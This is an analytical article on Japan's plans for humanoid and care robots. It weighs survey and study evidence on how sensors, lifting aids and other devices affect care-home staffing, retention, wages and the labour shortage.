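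Hayashibe's project will add a sense of touch to an existing DENSO robot, and then build a more dexterous one to harvest crops, strip leaves and train plants along supports. According to the project summary, Japan's farm workforce fell by more than 55% in 13 years, which is probably an exaggeration. The farm ministry counted about 2.05 million people who mainly worked on their own farms in 2010 and 1.16 million in 2023, a fall of 43%. Comparing the 2023 figure with a broader 2010 count of 2.61 million, which included people who did some farming but mainly kept house or studied, gives a fall of 55%. Even a 43% fall is much steeper than the decline in the working-age population, so the case for labor-saving machines in farming is strong. Those machines need not be humanoids, though, since a greenhouse can be laid out to suit a simpler robot.

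The Strategy Council approved the new plan for Goal 3 on July 14, 2026, and said extra money was needed to speed it up. The Cabinet Office expects the money to pay for more research themes, more prototypes and more AI specialists. Kuniyoshi wants several copies of each robot so that teams can test more tasks and improve the designs faster.

### The market for humanoids

A survey of the 2025 world humanoid market in Kuniyoshi's report found no confirmed case of a company making or shipping a humanoid for medical care, welfare, homes, farms, construction or disaster sites. These are the areas in which Japan most wants humanoids. Companies did make or ship 6,624 for entertainment, 1,962 as guides and 1,656 for manufacturing.

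CSTI chose humanoids as an answer to the care shortage without a commercial example to learn from, and the case for them in care rests on prototypes such as AIREC. The lack of a commercial example does not rule out humanoids in care, since developers had good reason to begin with entertainment and factories, where a robot does not have to lift a frail person.

The survey also gives a forecast of $8.8 trillion in humanoid sales in 2050, up from $1.5 billion in 2025. Medicine, welfare and education, grouped as one category, would account for $594 billion, or about 7%. Homes, services and farming would each be at least three times as large. If the forecast is right, investors will have more reason to develop robots for these markets than for care homes.

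The forecast deserves little weight. The survey combines one estimate for 2035 with another for 2050, and fills in the years between by assuming that the market grows 41.5% a year from its 2025 level. These figures are inconsistent, so the market appears to jump by 80% in 2036.

Kuniyoshi expects the United States and China to keep their lead in mass production and in training robots on huge amounts of data, so Goal 3 is to concentrate on robots that learn on the spot from a few examples and use a sense of touch. This approach fits care fairly well because every resident's body and room are different and data on intimate care are hard to collect. It is also risky because robots trained on far more data may become adaptable enough before Goal 3's methods are ready.

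The government is also pursuing AI robots outside Goal 3. Its investment plan for AI and semiconductors aims to use data from Japanese factories to bring them into use soon, while Goal 3 pursues riskier research for 2050. In 2026, the industry ministry separately set an aim of 10 million AI robots in 18 fields by 2040, also citing the shortage of workers. Japan's working-age population will fall by about 11 million between 2025 and 2040, so this would mean almost one robot for each person lost. But if each robot saved only one hour of an eight-hour shift, 10 million robots would do the work of 1.25 million people.

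## 2021 to 2026: what studies found when care homes used robots

Japanese care homes already use robots such as lifting aids, bed sensors and talking machines, which are far simpler than those being developed under Goals 1 and 3. Studies of how these devices affect staff partly test the substitution argument.

The health ministry projects that Japan will need 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. That shortfall is 21% of the workforce needed in 2040. To make up for it, technology alone would have to save 21% of care hours, or about 100 minutes of every eight-hour shift.

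The 21% figure is an average for the whole sector, including home visits and day centers. If devices saved no time in a quarter of the work, they would have to save 28% of the time in the rest. Technology need not close the gap alone, but 21% is a useful yardstick for judging the size of a saving.

### One care home and three robots

Between 2014 and 2018, the anthropologist James Wright spent three months with engineers running a large government project on care robots, and then seven months in a care home. This fieldwork led to the book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), which Wright discussed with the anthropologist Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots*.

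The home tried Hug, a lifting robot; Paro, a robot seal that keeps residents company; and Pepper, a small humanoid that entertains them. Staff had to move, clean, store, maintain and update the machines. Wright argues that this deskilled their work, because looking after robots replaced talking to residents and getting to know them.

The care workers rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, even though it seemed the most useful, since over 80% of them had back pain. They wanted to care for people with their own hands, and one said that the robot moved residents "like a piece of luggage". The staff did not object to technology in general. They kept records on tablets, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners for a job nobody wanted.

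The study covered only one home and three robots that are now old, and better training or equipment might have changed the result. In the interview, Wright lists the extra tasks but does not say how much time they took or how much time the robots saved. The study is therefore better evidence of why staff may stop using a robot than of how robots affect total working time.

### Surveys of nursing homes

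*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About 26% used robots, most often monitoring devices that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls.

Homes that buy robots tend to be larger and are more likely to have a personnel manager, so differences in staffing between them and other homes could have causes other than robots. The economists therefore used differences in how many robots each prefecture planned to subsidize. Homes were more likely to have a robot where these plans were more generous. If the plans affected staffing only through robots, any staffing differences associated with the plans can be attributed to robots.

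Estimated this way, robots increased the number of care workers by about 28% and the number of nurses by about 39%. All of the increase was in workers on flexible contracts, many of them part-time. Robots also made managers 26 percentage points less likely to call staff retention a problem.

These estimates depend heavily on the method. In a comparison that adjusts for other differences between homes but does not use the subsidies, homes with robots had only about 4% more care workers, which could be chance, and retention was almost the same. The paper also reports that robots roughly doubled the number of care workers on flexible contracts, but its estimate is in logarithms, and an exact conversion gives nearly three times as many, a surprisingly large effect for devices that were mostly monitors.

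The survey did not record hours either. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that replacing one full-time worker with two part-timers gives a home more staff but not necessarily more staff time. Their results cannot show whether robots saved any of the 21%.

Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found in their 2021 working paper, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses. They took this as a sign that the work had become less of a burden, but nurses might not welcome lighter work if it comes with lower pay.

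Three of the same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025), followed homes from 2020 to 2022 in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. They found that employment and retention again rose with robot use, most strongly for monitoring devices and workers on flexible contracts. Care workers shifted their effort toward tasks that need a human touch. Homes with robots restrained residents less often, and fewer residents had pressure ulcers. But falls were more common in homes with robots that help residents move about. These are correlations, and well-run homes may simply be more likely to buy robots.

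When a robot helps a care home keep its staff, the home still has those workers' hours, but each resident needs as much staff time as before. This is closer to the participation argument than to the argument that robots can replace workers.

Retention could still matter a great deal. To close the gap by 2040, the sector must gain about 32,000 workers a year, or 1.5% of the 2022 workforce. About 15% of care workers in the 2017 sample left their employer in a year. Cutting that rate to 13.5% would be enough if the workforce were otherwise stable and all the extra workers who stayed would otherwise have left care altogether. But many leavers take another care job, so when one home keeps more of its staff, other homes may have fewer people to hire.

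In a ministry survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 14.3% of people who had left care jobs gave back pain as a reason. On the same generous assumptions, retaining all the workers who leave with back pain would more than close the gap. The staff's rejection of Hug matters because lifting aids might help the workforce more by preventing back pain than by saving time.

### Which devices homes use

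The Care Work Foundation surveyed 8,955 care providers in October 2025. Among residential facilities, 66.7% used bed sensors every day and 9.1% used transfer aids, which help staff move a person between bed and chair, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026). Only 1.0% of all providers used robots that talk with residents. Sensors were more common than transfer aids even though subsidies cover up to 1 million yen for a transfer or bathing robot and only 300,000 yen for other devices.

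The health ministry ran its own survey from September to November 2025 and received 6,875 replies, a response rate of 35%. The table shows how many providers had installed each device, how many of those had stopped using it, and the average price.

| Device | Installed, residential and overnight care | Installed, home-visit services | Stopped using it, all services | Average price per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
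| Monitoring devices | 47.2% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 254,000 yen |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 3.32 million yen |
| Transfer aids | 15.8% | 2.4% | 18.7% | 570,000 yen |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 0.3% | 11.8% | 518,000 yen |
| Communication devices | 2.9% | 0.7% | 18.8% | 394,000 yen |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 0.3% | 12.8% | 418,000 yen |

The ministry's figure for monitoring is lower than the Foundation's, probably because the surveys covered different mixes of facilities or defined the devices differently. Both surveys show that homes prefer sensors to machines that lift people.

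The share of providers that stopped using each type of device fits Wright's observations well. Nearly a fifth of those that had installed transfer aids or communication devices no longer used them, but hardly any had stopped using monitoring devices. A sensor under a mattress needs little attention, while staff must fetch a lifting aid and fit it to the resident each time.

Price is another obstacle. Among providers with none of the devices, 67.9% said the purchase cost was a burden. The average long-stay nursing home in the 2017 study had 62 residents, so monitors for all of them would cost about 16 million yen at the average price.

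### Time saved at night

Of the 2,705 providers using monitoring devices, only 3.3% had cut the number of night staff. Night shifts should be the easiest place for sensors to save labor, since staff can check on sleeping residents without walking from room to room. Many providers did change their rounds: 40.4% had replaced fixed rounds with visits that depended on a resident's condition, and 35.8% made fewer rounds.

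Sensors reduced the night rounds at a private home in Fukuoka, according to the health ministry's report on its 2025 technology trials, but there was no other work to do at that hour, so the home decided to use the time to analyze accidents. This may make residents safer, but it does not fill a vacancy, because a home must keep enough people on duty for a fall or a fire even if the rest of the night is quiet. Sensors can also create work. A rehabilitation facility told the ministry that some residents set off the alarm so often that staff had to keep returning to their rooms. The facility bought cameras to see which alarms mattered.

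Since 2024 the government has let some homes, mostly private ones, employ fewer care workers if they use several technologies and divide tasks well. They may have 3.33 residents per worker instead of 3, which cuts the required staff by 10%, less than half of the 21% yardstick. By mid-January 2026, only 27 of about 6,000 homes of this type had filed to use the rule.

Take-up may be low partly because homes need more staff than the law requires, so a lower minimum doesn't help them. The long-stay homes in the 2017 study had one care worker or nurse for every 1.2 residents, compared with a legal minimum of one for every three, although counting part-timers as full workers exaggerates the difference.

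The ministry tested the lower ratio in 12 homes in 2025. Care workers recorded their tasks minute by minute on five weekdays before the change and in two later periods. The homes moved some staff from direct care to chores and stopped counting them in the ratio, although these workers could still help in an emergency. A home that passed could therefore look after its residents with fewer direct care workers, but might still need as many staff overall.

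### Home visits and rural areas

Home-visit services report the worst shortages, but they have few of these devices. A carer who travels between houses cannot bring a bathing machine, and a lifting aid bought for each client would sit idle for most of the day. Software is more common, and about 29% of home-visit services used programs for care records and similar work. One provider said smartphones let its carers write up notes and go straight home, with almost no overtime.

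This saves office time and travel, which is especially valuable in rural areas, but it does not shorten the time it takes to wash or dress someone. A sensor in the home could spare a carer a trip just to check on a client, though a client who needs a clean diaper still has to wait for a carer.

Rural providers may also be slower to adopt technology. In the 2017 study, larger nursing homes were more likely to have robots, and a small home has fewer residents to spread the cost across. The Longevity Society Development Center reports that home-visit services list their staff's high average age among their main business problems. Equipment that protects older carers' backs could be especially helpful to these services if it were light enough to carry on visits.

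### Higher pay, foreign workers and family carers

Full-time care workers earned an average of 348,690 yen a month in July 2026, 5% more than a year earlier, according to 福祉新聞's *介護職の平均給与34万9000円 前年同月より1万6000円増* (2026). Pay rose most for those with one year of service, by nearly 30,000 yen. The average covers only providers that receive a government supplement for raising pay, so it does not show how much of the pay gap with other industries has closed.

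That gap was 83,000 yen a month in fiscal 2024. Closing it for all 2.1 million care workers would have cost about 2.1 trillion yen a year if they had all worked full-time, and somewhat less in practice. Most homes could not have paid for this themselves. Special nursing homes had an average margin of 0.7% in fiscal 2025, and 49.1% of them ran a deficit, according to 日本時事新聞's *デイサービスの収支差率、6.2％から1.4％に低下 介護全体は4.3％ 厚労省の経営実態調査* (2026). Since the government sets prices, large raises would have to come from taxes, premiums or users' fees. Thin margins also make it hard for homes to buy robots, so raises and robots would have to be funded from the same limited money.

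After accounting for size and location, Eggleston and colleagues still found that homes trying to improve wages to keep staff were more likely to have robots in 2017.

Foreign workers are another alternative to robots. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who has written about *Innovation 25*, the government's 2007 vision of life with robots, argues that Japan's leaders prefer robots to immigrants. Eggleston and colleagues similarly describe Japan as turning to technology while avoiding large-scale immigration.

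This describes official thinking in 2007 better than current practice. Japan first admitted care workers and nurses under trade agreements with Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, and in 2019 it added a visa for workers with specified skills. About 16% of the nursing homes in the 2017 study had hired foreign workers. By late 2025, 65.1% of the special nursing homes in the survey by 溝川 employed foreign workers. The samples differ, but the increase is too large for that difference to explain most of it.

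Individual homes do not seem to choose between robots and foreign workers either. In 2017, 20.8% of homes with robots employed foreign workers, against 14.3% of other homes. Eggleston and colleagues found no sign that the robots caused this difference. It may well arise because managers who cannot find staff try both.

Japan needs to gain 32,000 care workers a year, which is less than a tenth of its net gain of foreign residents through migration in 2025. However, employers in other industries want the same people, and keeping them can be difficult. Many foreign nurses who passed Japan's national examination between 2008 and 2019 later left the country, partly because of language requirements and hard working conditions.

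Kenji Kushida, a political economist, argues that Japan's demography creates real demand for automation. The spread of bed sensors supports this, since care homes keep using them and pay for much of the equipment themselves. But demand for a 254,000-yen sensor is weak evidence of demand for humanoid robots, and it does not rule out Robertson's view of why officials find robots attractive.

Relatives provide much of the care that paid workers do not, and technology has reached them even less. Danely spent years studying people in Japan who look after older relatives, some of them around the clock, and found that robots never came up in their conversations. The carers talked about touch and physical closeness. Danely argues that they need more support, including from professional care workers. Relatives on call day and night would need time off from caring before they could work through an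 avatar, and paid carers would have to take over during that time, at least until robots can safely be left alone with the older person.

### What applies to humanoids and avatars

The night-staffing problem also applies to humanoids. Even if AIREC, the care humanoid under Goal 3, learns to change diapers, a home will need one fewer night worker only if the robot can also handle emergencies or enough other staff are nearby.

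Wright's findings apply in part to humanoid robots. A humanoid that walks to the bedside removes one of the chores that Hug created, because no care worker has to push it there. Someone will still have to clean, repair and update it. The objection to handling people like luggage may be stronger for a robot that undresses and wipes them. In earlier research reviewed by Eggleston and colleagues, nursing staff were fairly open to robots for heavy or indirect work but worried about using them for bathing, feeding and companionship.

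The gains in retention and quality of care come mainly from homes with monitoring devices, so they are not evidence that humanoid robots would bring the same gains. Sensors alert staff when a resident needs help, but staff still provide it. A humanoid would provide the help itself, so its effects on jobs and residents could be quite different, for better or worse. The small savings from sensors also don't imply that a capable humanoid would save little.

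Chores may be a more promising start than intimate care. At a Tokyo trade fair in October 2026, the developer Enactic showed a robot called Ena that folded a T-shirt and put it in a bag, according to 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]*. The company is training it to clean and sort laundry so that care workers do not have to. But a chore robot will have to be cheaper or easier to find than an assistant, because 39% of providers in the ministry's survey already pay assistants to do this kind of work. Of those providers, 72.7% said it let care workers concentrate on skilled care.

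None of these studies tested avatars as Goal 1 defines them. Communication devices are the closest equivalent, but most have no human operator who can hold a real conversation, and few homes use them. At the fair, an employee controlled Ena remotely, much as an operator would control an avatar, so folding the T-shirt still took a person's time.
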